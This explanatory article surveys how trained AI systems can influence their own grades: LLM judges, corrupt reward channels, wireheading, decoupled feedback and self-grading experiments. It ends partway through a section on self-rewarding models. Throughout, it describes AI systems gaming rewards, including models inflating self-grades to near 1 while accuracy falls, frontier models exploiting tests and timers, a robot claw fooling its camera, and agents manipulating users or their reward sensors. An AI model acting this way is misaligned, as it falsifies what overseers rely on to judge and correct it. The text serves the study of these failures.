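# Self-reported value: when the thing being judged shapes its own evaluation

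## How a model's output can reach its own grade

Self-reported value is a grade that the graded system can influence by some means other than doing better work. It matters in machine learning because developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher. The score often comes from something the output can influence: the model's own verdict on its answer, another model that reads the answer, or a set of tests that the model helped to write. Training makes whatever earned a high grade more common, even if the grade was undeserved. In the worst case the feedback is unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing observed during training could show that the grade is wrong.

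### Rewards and policies

Most of these arrangements belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard model. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the action helps determine the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the paper's running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

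Language models fit the same framework. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a reward that often arrives only once, when the answer is complete. The policy is the language model. The judge is whatever grades the model's output, which may be a person, a program, another model or the policy itself.

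Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. For a single output, the corresponding terms are its true value (how good it is by the standard the designers care about) and its reported value (the grade that reaches the training process).

The training step uses only the reported value. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to one question. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge gives four answers the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less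 likely. If the second answer is wrong and the judge missed the error, it still gets the same advantage as the first.

### Preference pairs

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, so much training data consists of prompts with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to score well on that model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, treats the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the probability the policy now gives it divided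 by the probability the starting model gave it. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order.

The arithmetic in Rafailov and colleagues' method is the same whether a person or a model picks the preferred answer, though they had human preferences in mind. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which a language model scores its own answers, uses the scores to pair them, trains on those pairs and repeats the cycle.

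### Language models as judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models to grade other language models. The judge can compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

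The same study found that GPT-4 sometimes marked a wrong answer to an elementary mathematics problem as right, even though it could solve the problem when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. In a test of ten questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, it made this error in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution, it made the error in 3. A test of ten questions on a 2023 model is little evidence about current judges. The result is still a reason for caution about the 80% figure, because agreement on ordinary answers does not measure how a judge handles answers that were selected in training because they pass that judge. The risk is greatest for a reference-free judge, which grades without a known correct answer.

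Developers use such judges anyway because human labels are costly and experts are scarce. Automatic checks work for mathematics with known solutions and for code with tests, but seldom for creative writing or long agent tasks. Yang and colleagues add that people need more time to check longer chains of reasoning, and may need a model's help with tasks near the limit of expert difficulty. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which required only a small set of human annotations.

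Letting a model grade itself can work well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a policy with 4 billion parameters wrote and scored its own grading criteria. After training on those scores, it succeeded on about 74.8% of tasks in the TextCraft-Synth benchmark, compared with 73.1% when a much larger external model wrote the criteria and did the scoring. The margin is small, and training the self-written criteria worked best when it drew on verified successes and failures, so the policy's self-assessments were not the only evidence used. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it rests less on independent evidence.

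### Measuring a judge's error

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. The judge, which has no answer key, accepts 27 of the 30 right answers and 35 of the 70 wrong ones.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of all answers that the judge accepts | 62/100 = 0.62 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | 30/100 = 0.30 |
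| Judge–truth gap | Pass rate minus accuracy | 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | 35/70 = 0.50 |

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the gap equals the share of wrong answers times the false-positive rate, minus the share of right answers times the rate at which the judge rejects them. Here that is 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.32. The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the score of a policy that is nearly always right can't be inflated much, no matter how lax the judge is.

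A small gap doesn't prove that the judge is good, though. If the judge had accepted 20 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the two kinds of error would have cancelled out, giving a pass rate of 0.30 and a gap of zero even though a third of the accepted answers were wrong. The false-positive rate therefore needs separate attention, particularly during training, when the policy may drift toward the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

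Both measures require knowing which answers are correct. The training process in the example receives only the pass rate, 0.62. A rise to 0.80 after another round could mean that the model has learned more mathematics or that it has become better at getting errors past the judge. Zhou distinguishes these with a held-out check, which compares answers with known solutions. Neither the judge nor the policy has access to those solutions, and the check plays no part in training.

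### The second path

Ordinarily, an output affects its grade only by being better or worse. For example, a program that must pass hidden tests on a machine it cannot alter can raise its grade only by computing more of the right results, even if the tests are incomplete.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, formalize how a model's output can reach its own grade. The reward depends on an observation of the world, since the training process has no direct access to the true state. An action is task-focused if it changes the observation only by changing the state. A second path to the reward exists when some available action changes the observation directly, without changing the task's state.

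Everitt and colleagues propose looking for such paths before training starts by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. The agent can gain reward by influencing a quantity only if that quantity lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Even then, the incentive may be absent or negligible, depending on how strong the effects are. Finding a second path therefore identifies a risk, but only experiments can show how much a given policy exploits it.

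Much depends on whether a model discovers the exploit during training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that in most studies of the problem, exploiting the reward channel is already the best strategy under the reward as written, and that the open question is whether agents discover it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a suggestive comparison within one family of models. On a tool-use benchmark with exploitable rewards, DeepSeek-V3 took the exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

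### Where the output gets in

A model can influence its grade most directly by writing the score itself. The model writes an answer and then a number, which the trainer uses as the reward. A higher number therefore earns a higher reward regardless of the answer's quality. Africa and Ting tested this incentive by training models on their own grades.

A separate judge closes that route, but the answer can still mislead the judge, which has to read it. Zhou argues that once a reference-free judge sees a candidate answer, it scores how plausible that answer looks. Wrong answers that look right then pass, and training rewards the policy for producing them.

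Other methods create the label themselves instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Liu and colleagues describe one called TTRL, which samples many answers to the same question from the policy, treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the samples that match it. Each sample therefore counts as a vote on the answer it is graded against. If the policy makes the same mistake most of the time, TTRL treats that mistake as correct and rewards it.

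In longer tasks the judge may never see the work directly and must rely on a summary, a written chain of reasoning or a camera image. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and human supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. Text can mislead evaluators too. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted incorrect responses more often.

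A model can also influence the tests, facts and preferences on which its grade depends. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes a policy that writes its own grading criteria and earns reward for meeting them, and acknowledges the risk that it will write a few trivial ones. *EvalSafetyGap* lists cases, reported by the evaluation organisation METR, in which frontier models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". If so, the algorithms partly produce the approval used to grade them.

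### Wireheading and the badly specified reward

Researchers use "reward hacking" for any case where a policy gets reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into two kinds. In reward gaming, the reward function mistakenly rewards undesired behaviour, and the agent exploits the mistake. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, if designers want good summaries but reward word count, a policy can game the reward by padding its summaries, even though the counter works correctly. It would be tampering if it wrote the word count into the log itself, which would get it the reward without any padding.

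"Wireheading" is the usual name for controlling the reward measurement. Africa and Ting trace it to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. In machine learning, Everitt and Hutter described agents "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward", a phrase quoted in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) singled out wireheading as a form of reward hacking that seemed especially hard to avoid. Africa and Ting use the word for any manipulation of the measurement, while Everitt and colleagues use it mainly for changes to the reward function or its output. They treat false inputs to that function separately, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

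The boundary between tampering and gaming is blurry. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls the distinction "somewhat imprecise" and notes that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the effects of tampering show up in the state it evaluates. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI that fakes the appearance of the diamond has gamed a bad specification if the written reward is for the appearance, but has tampered with the inputs if the written reward is for the diamond itself. A convincing wrong answer to a mathematics problem could likewise be either, depending on whether the designers wrote down "the judge accepts" or "the answer is correct".

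The difference still affects the remedy. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal. Replacing the word counter with a sound measure of quality would fix the padded summaries. It would not help where the policy writes its own score, because the policy would still supply the number however exactly the designers described a good summary.

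## When a claim of high value can never be contradicted

Theorists studied learners that control their own rewards well before anyone trained language models on their own grades. In 2011, Ring and Orseau modelled such a learner in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using a hypothetical device called the delusion box that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program that the box uses to turn the world's output into what the agent observes. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

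### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau considered which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four plan perfectly and differ only in what they maximise.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is one of its inputs, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that it has a box. If P is the probability it assigns to having one, using the box earns more than P per step on average. Not using it earns less than P × r + (1 − P), where r is the average reward per step the agent expects without the box. Using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

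The goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends on its observations matching a goal, programs the box to produce matching observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to replace the world's output with an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises what it learns about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output would teach it nothing about the world.

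Ring and Orseau present these as informal arguments about agents with unlimited computing power. The arguments show what such agents have an incentive to do, but not how quickly a real system would act on that incentive.

### True and reported reward

A learner can end up in much the same position by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reads the maximum, although the robot is doing nothing useful.

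Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard name for the model of states, actions and rewards described earlier. There are finitely many states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The addition is a corruption function C, which converts the true reward in a state into the reward that the learner receives there:

reported reward in s = C(s, R(s))

C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the true reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. A state is corrupt if its reported and true rewards differ. Everitt and colleagues call the model a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

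The same model covers a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. It doesn't distinguish gaming from tampering, because the learner receives a misleading number either way. Corruption differs from ordinary noise, which averages out over repeated visits. The shower sensor reads 1 every time, so more visits don't correct the average.

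Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for someone who already knows how the world works. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret across the worlds the learner can't rule out at the start.

In a small simulation, a learner moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The learner used Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. After a million steps, its average reported reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was less than 0.01. It missed almost all the true reward by favoring a tile whose reading was only 0.1 higher than the goal's. Adding three more goal tiles made no real difference.

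### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm, however clever, can solve the simulated learner's problem in general. Suppose that rewards run in even steps from 0 to 1, and that the learner can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

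1. Take any world and build its mirror by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r. Give the mirror a new corruption function that undoes this change before applying the old one, so that an input x in state s produces C(s, 1 − x).
2. The reported reward in the mirror is then C(s, 1 − (1 − r)), which equals C(s, r), the reported reward in the original. Everything else about the two worlds is the same. The learner therefore sees the same histories in both, and any policy behaves identically in both.
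3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that earns a total of G over t steps in the original earns t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original, and m the lowest. The highest possible total in the mirror is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Now choose as the original the world in which M − m is largest. There, M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, which proves the theorem.

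With invented numbers, suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes in the kitchen.

| | Shower, reported | Shower, true | Kitchen, reported | Kitchen, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mirror world | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that always bakes has no regret in the original world but loses 80 in the mirror world, where the shower is the best place. A robot that always showers loses 80 in the original. A robot that spends 50 steps in each place loses 40 in both worlds, and no other split has a smaller worst-case loss. Hedging can therefore halve the worst loss, which is where the factor of one half comes from, but nothing the robot observes can help it do better.

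Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, the reported reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem is useful because it forces designers to specify what connection they are assuming.

### Treating the reward as evidence

One possible remedy is to treat the reported reward only as evidence about the true reward, not as the quantity to maximise. A Bayesian learner starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, updates them as readings arrive, and maximises the true reward it expects. If it concluded that the shower sensor was faulty, it would leave the shower.

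Everitt and colleagues proved that such a learner can do nearly as badly as possible, even in a world they designed to be easy. At most a fixed number of states, q, are corrupt. The learner can move between any two states and stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are also plentiful. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of at least 0.5.

To see why the learner fails, take ten states with reported rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, two of which may be corrupt. Once the learner has visited all ten, it gets no new evidence, because further visits repeat the same readings. Suppose it then favours the state with a reported reward of 1.0. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state with a reported reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. This world meets all the conditions, because only two states are corrupt and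 the true rewards are the same ten numbers in a different order. The learner sees the same readings in this world, so it settles in the same state and gets 0.9 less than it could at every step.

With n possibly corrupt states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n, which approaches the maximum as n grows. Different starting beliefs don't solve the problem, because whichever state the learner ends up preferring, some possible world gives that state the lowest true reward. The proof covers all starting beliefs except those so evenly balanced that the learner never comes to prefer one state.

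This result concerns the worst world the learner can't rule out. A Bayesian learner does as well as any learner could when performance is averaged over its own beliefs, so it may do well if those beliefs are accurate. But its designers have to supply accurate beliefs about where corruption occurs, because the reported rewards can't correct mistaken ones. There is also reason to take the worst case seriously. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the shower and boat-racing examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption occurred at random.

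### A second source of information

The problem is that states in ordinary reinforcement learning are self-observing, meaning that the learner finds out a state's reward only by being in it. The robot learns the shower's value from a sensor that malfunctions in the shower, so no later observation contradicts the inflated reading. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the same point about actions in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. If an action tampers with the feedback, a standard learner never gets uncorrupted feedback about that action.

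Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets the learner find out about states other than the one it is in. At each step it receives the name of a randomly chosen state and a reading of that state's reward. The reading is blank if the learner can't observe that reward from its current state. For instance, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth.

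Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. With decoupled feedback, it can read both states' rewards from either state, and from each it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table lists which states would have to be corrupt to produce these readings.

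| True rewards (first, second) | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Neither state | Neither state |
| 0, 0 | Second state | Both states |
| 1, 1 | First state | Both states |
| 1, 0 | Both states | Both states |

At most one state can be corrupt, so ordinary feedback rules out only the last row and leaves three possibilities. Decoupled feedback leaves only the first row, because any other pair of true rewards would require wrong readings in both states.

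The two sets of readings happened to agree. If they had disagreed, the learner could have inferred that one state was corrupt but not which one. Everitt and colleagues give a condition that guarantees success whatever the readings are. The learner must be able to observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states.

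If the learner can observe the shower's value from a safe state, it can trust that reading. Otherwise it can take a majority vote among readings from different states. If q is 3 and the learner can observe the shower from seven states, at most three readings are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. With six states, the vote could tie at three to three.

When the condition holds and the learner can travel between all the states, it can learn every true reward in a finite expected time. The Bayesian learner's average regret per step then falls to zero. The proof relies on random wandering, and its upper limit on the learning time is nearly 10<sup>17</sup> steps for a 25-tile grid with five possible moves, though a sensible learner would need far fewer.

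### Which kinds of feedback qualify

With ordinary reward, the learner can observe each state's reward only from that state. A single state is more than 2q states only if q is zero, so ordinary reward meets the condition only when there is no corruption.

Everitt and colleagues think stories could satisfy the majority clause. A system that learns human values from novels, news reports and fairy tales could hear about showers while it is in almost any room, so it could easily have more than 2q places from which to learn the shower's value. Occasional careful evaluation by a person can satisfy the safe-state clause. The robot can return to a laboratory where its designers have made sure the sensors work, and a supervisor there can tell it what any situation is worth.

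Inferring preferences from a person's behaviour is a borderline case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what someone does and works out which reward would explain it. An action mostly shows how the person ranks the states they could reach next, so the agent may be able to observe a given state's value from only a few states. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample to some researchers' argument that such agents are safe because they use what they see only as evidence and gain nothing by corrupting it.

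The counterexample has two states, which we can picture as rooms. The robot can go to either room, or it can wait and let the person's choice affect where they end up. Whenever the robot waits in the second room, it sees the person choose the second room, yet half the time they end up in the first. One explanation is that the person prefers the second room but stays there only half the time. Another is that the person prefers the first room and keeps choosing it but gets there only half the time, and the robot misreads the choice because its perception is faulty in the second room.

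Both explanations predict everything the robot sees. Waiting in the first room doesn't help, because the person's choice has no effect there. If the robot considers faulty perception the less likely explanation, it will stay in the second room forever, even if the person wants to be in the first. Everitt and colleagues note that this trap is harder to construct than the shower example, so inferring preferences may still be less vulnerable than learning from ordinary rewards.

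Everitt and colleagues' favourable conclusions about stories and careful evaluation apply to faults that depend on where the learner is, such as a broken sensor, but not to mistakes in the source. If the supervisor is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it, as it does when a model's own samples share an error. They acknowledge that without further assumptions, the learner can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

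Even when the evidence is sufficient, a learner may not use it well. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a game in which one of two buttons gives a point and a scorekeeper reports each result. After four rounds the reports may reverse, either because the buttons swapped values or because the scorekeeper began to reverse every result. The reports are identical in both cases. Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the true result of one round next to the scorekeeper's report. Under the rules, a scorekeeper that starts reversing results does so in every later round, so this one record is enough to tell the two cases apart.

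With the record in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B recognised a reversing scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was accurate and nothing had changed, the model still said the scorekeeper was reversing results in 38% of cases. It made no such errors when the prompt stated the answer, so it had understood the question. Even on histories where the Qwen models had recognised the reversal, they took the scorekeeper's reports about a new pair of buttons at face value more than 80% of the time when asked in a separate prompt. These are older models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models may do much better. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can reach the wrong answer even when the record is sufficient to settle the question.

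### Unfalsifiable grades and unchecked grades

In the mirror-world argument, a grade is unfalsifiable if it is right in one possible world and wrong in another, the training process can't rule out either world, and both worlds produce the same observations whatever the learner does. If some available action would produce different observations in the two worlds, the grade can be contradicted, even if nobody has checked it.

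*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example of an unchecked reward. The learner can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button, and it is penalized for each step it takes before collecting a coin. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume anything untested is as good as possible. An optimistic learner values a small coin and a large one equally, so it takes the small one because it is closer. It never presses the button, which would show it the difference, because doing so seems like a waste of time.

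Fear can have the same effect as optimism. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. If an action has led to a brief deletion of its code, the agent eventually stops trying that action, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

Partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory that separates what a learner loses from what it observes, measures how much worse a learner does in these situations. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) divides such problems by how the smallest achievable worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If the learner can compare any two relevant actions using only observations from actions at least as good as those two, regret grows roughly as the square root of T. If the comparison requires observations from worse actions, regret grows roughly as T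 to the power of two-thirds. If the observations can't settle the comparison at all, regret grows in proportion to T. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 in the first case, 10,000 in the second and 1,000,000 in the third. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) calls problems of the third kind "hopeless".

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More exploration or a larger audit budget can deal with unchecked grades, but unfalsifiable ones require a new source of information, since a million more readings from the shower would be as uninformative as the first.

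Whether a grade can be falsified depends on who is checking it. The robot's owner could refute the sensor's reading by opening the bathroom door. Zhou's held-out check also comes from outside, but it plays no part in training, so the policy still receives the wrong grade. Giving the policy a larger reward doesn't clarify what the reward means either. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

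An unfalsifiable grade doesn't always lead to a bad decision. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if one policy is optimal under every reward function that the learner can't distinguish from the true one. The two-state example is therefore solvable even with ordinary feedback. In all three remaining possibilities, the second state is at least as good as the first, so the learner can safely stay there without knowing what it is worth. This works only because the first state's reading was 0, the lowest possible value. If rewards could also be 0.5 and the first state's reading had been 0.5, the second state might be worth more or less than the first, and no single policy would be optimal in every case.

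*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends assuming that a reward is as low as possible if it can never be observed, and finding the best policy on that assumption. A robot that followed this rule would treat the shower as worthless, but only if it knew that the shower's reward was missing. It could easily recognise a blank reading, but it couldn't distinguish a false reading of 1 from a true one.

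### What the assumptions buy

Any way around the No Free Lunch theorem requires an assumption about corruption, and different assumptions allow different methods. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true rewards vary smoothly, so that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, on a scale the designers choose. A corrupt state then stands out as a spike. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate this limit and removes the worst one at a time until no violations remain.

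The algorithm was tested on a grid where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 on the way to a goal, except in two corners where the reported reward is 11 but the true reward is only 6. An ordinary learner settled in a corner and earned an average true reward of 48. A learner using the algorithm earned 64, the same as one that received the true rewards, though it took about 1.8 times as many training episodes. The method doesn't need a limit on the number of corrupt states, because it checks each state against its neighbours. But it depends on choosing the right measure of distance, and it would miss an inflated region where the reported reward rises gradually enough at the edges to look natural.

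Uesato and colleagues instead assume that tampering adds the same amount to all feedback given in a particular state, whatever the feedback is about. Under this assumption, their method, decoupled approval, removes the incentive to tamper.

The fixed limit q is harder to defend when a learner seeks out high readings, because it limits how many states are corrupt but not how much time the learner spends in them. In the simulation above, Q-learning got stuck on the single corrupt tile out of 25. A small q is reassuring only if the learner can cross-check readings or doesn't simply head for the highest one, as in quantilisation, which chooses randomly among high-reward states.

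The limit also treats corruption as a fixed feature of the world. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the learner's actions can influence the corruption, for example by building a delusion box. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulation platform for this situation. In one of its designs, the distance between two blocks represents the reward, and the agent can push the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the reading temporarily, while moving the other, the base block, falsifies it permanently.

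One push of the base block can make q very large. If the agent can stand in 25 places and the base block is either in position or displaced, there are 50 states, and the 25 with a displaced block are corrupt. A majority vote would need readings from more than 50 states, and only 50 exist.

The learner would then have to assume that a safe state exists, but that assumption can fail too. Kumar and colleagues assume that an agent can influence every channel through which it receives feedback, including the people who provide it. Their example is a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy and raises the assistant's ratings. A laboratory with perfect sensors wouldn't correct this, because the sensors would accurately record the opinion of someone the assistant had already changed. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt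 and colleagues expect such problems to become more common as agents become more capable. A limit on corruption that holds for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

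## Using the model's own score as its reward

The robot in the earlier example had to find, by chance, a shower that broke its sensor, but a language model that writes its own score can give any answer the top score. Africa and Ting describe self-scoring as a decision process in which each action has two parts, an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and the reward is g.

### Why the top score always pays

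Africa and Ting prove that a model maximising this reward should always give itself a 1. They assume that it can do this in every state, and that honest grading earns at most r<sub>task</sub> on average, which is below 1 because the model's work is imperfect. The model also discounts the future by a factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>k</sup>.

1. A model that writes 1 at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because no single reward exceeds 1.
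2. A model that grades honestly once and then does as well as possible earns at most r<sub>task</sub> now and γ/(1 − γ) later.
3. Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the later rewards cancel. Writing 1 is better by at least 1 − r<sub>task</sub>.

If honest grades average 0.6, the model loses an average of 0.4 per grade by grading honestly. The discount factor has dropped out, so the incentive to inflate grades is the same however heavily the model discounts future rewards. The incentive should be weakest on easy tasks, since a model that is right 99% of the time gains only 0.01 by inflating its grades.

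A correct answer and a page of nonsense get the same reward if the model grades both 1, so nothing in the feedback can show that a grade is wrong. The proof doesn't imply that answers get worse, however.

### Testing the incentive

To see whether real models follow this incentive, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. For summaries, "accuracy" meant ROUGE, a measure of how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training made an output more likely if its reward was above a running average of earlier rewards, and less likely if it was below.

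The runs differed in where the reward came from:

- **External reward:** the model only answered, and the reward came from the known answer.
- **Ignored grade:** the model answered and then graded itself, but the reward still came from the known answer.
- **Self-grade:** the model answered and graded itself, and its grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries and received those grades as reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With external reward, both were around 0.20. Under self-grading, grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews.

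The ignored-grade runs show how much of this inflation the reward caused. They used the same prompts as the self-grade runs, so the only difference was whether the grade affected the reward. On summaries, inflation was still about 0.55 in the ignored-grade runs, so the reward accounts for about 0.37. On the other two tasks, inflation in the ignored-grade runs was close to zero or negative.

Some of the 0.55 may come from ROUGE, which gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. A model that rates such a summary 0.75 isn't necessarily overconfident. Leaving the model's grade out of the reward doesn't teach it to grade well. The reward for a given answer is the same whatever grade follows, so on average the updates don't push the grade up or down. Correcting overconfidence would require rewarding accurate grades, and the trainer needs to know the right answers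 to do that.

Mistral behaved differently on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of about 0.75. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. However, the self-grade reward has no separate term for accuracy, so good work could increase the reward only while grades still varied and correct answers tended to get the higher ones. Once every grade was at the top, the reward favored neither right nor wrong answers, and Mistral may have kept a skill it already had. The published results don't settle which explanation is correct.

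### Objections and replies

A post on the web forum LessWrong, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, announced these results and drew several objections. One commenter noted that people judge ambiguous work such as summaries partly by taste, so a model that sincerely scored itself by its own taste would learn to please itself instead of its readers. The post's author agreed. The theory assumes that designers can identify some situations where the grade is sound. If the model's taste is the problem, there is no sound reward to recover. The same problem arises with the supervisor who is wrong about showers in every room.

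The commenter also noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve at the end of its run, and asked what would happen after 600 rounds. The author replied that the rise was within wide error bands, but that the question deserved a longer run. Once all grades reach the maximum, the reward no longer carries information, because under the update rule a reward that always equals its running average produces no update. A late recovery would therefore need some remaining variation in the grades.

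The author expected that two models grading each other would also inflate their grades if the tasks were hard enough, because each model's reward would still come from a judge that training was changing. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

The commenter doubted that the results would carry over to much larger models, and the author wanted to see the experiment repeated on a reasoning model with more than 100 billion parameters. Africa and Ting acknowledge that such a model might not inflate its own scores for reward, or might do so more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of how people use its self-assessments might inflate them to influence whether it gets deployed, even if they never affect its reward, and their experiment couldn't detect that. The post describes current practice as less worrying, since developers usually filter self-evaluation data before training on it.

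### Ranking the model's own answers

Developers who use a model's judgments for training usually separate the judging from the answering. The best-known early example comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. They then repeated this cycle twice:

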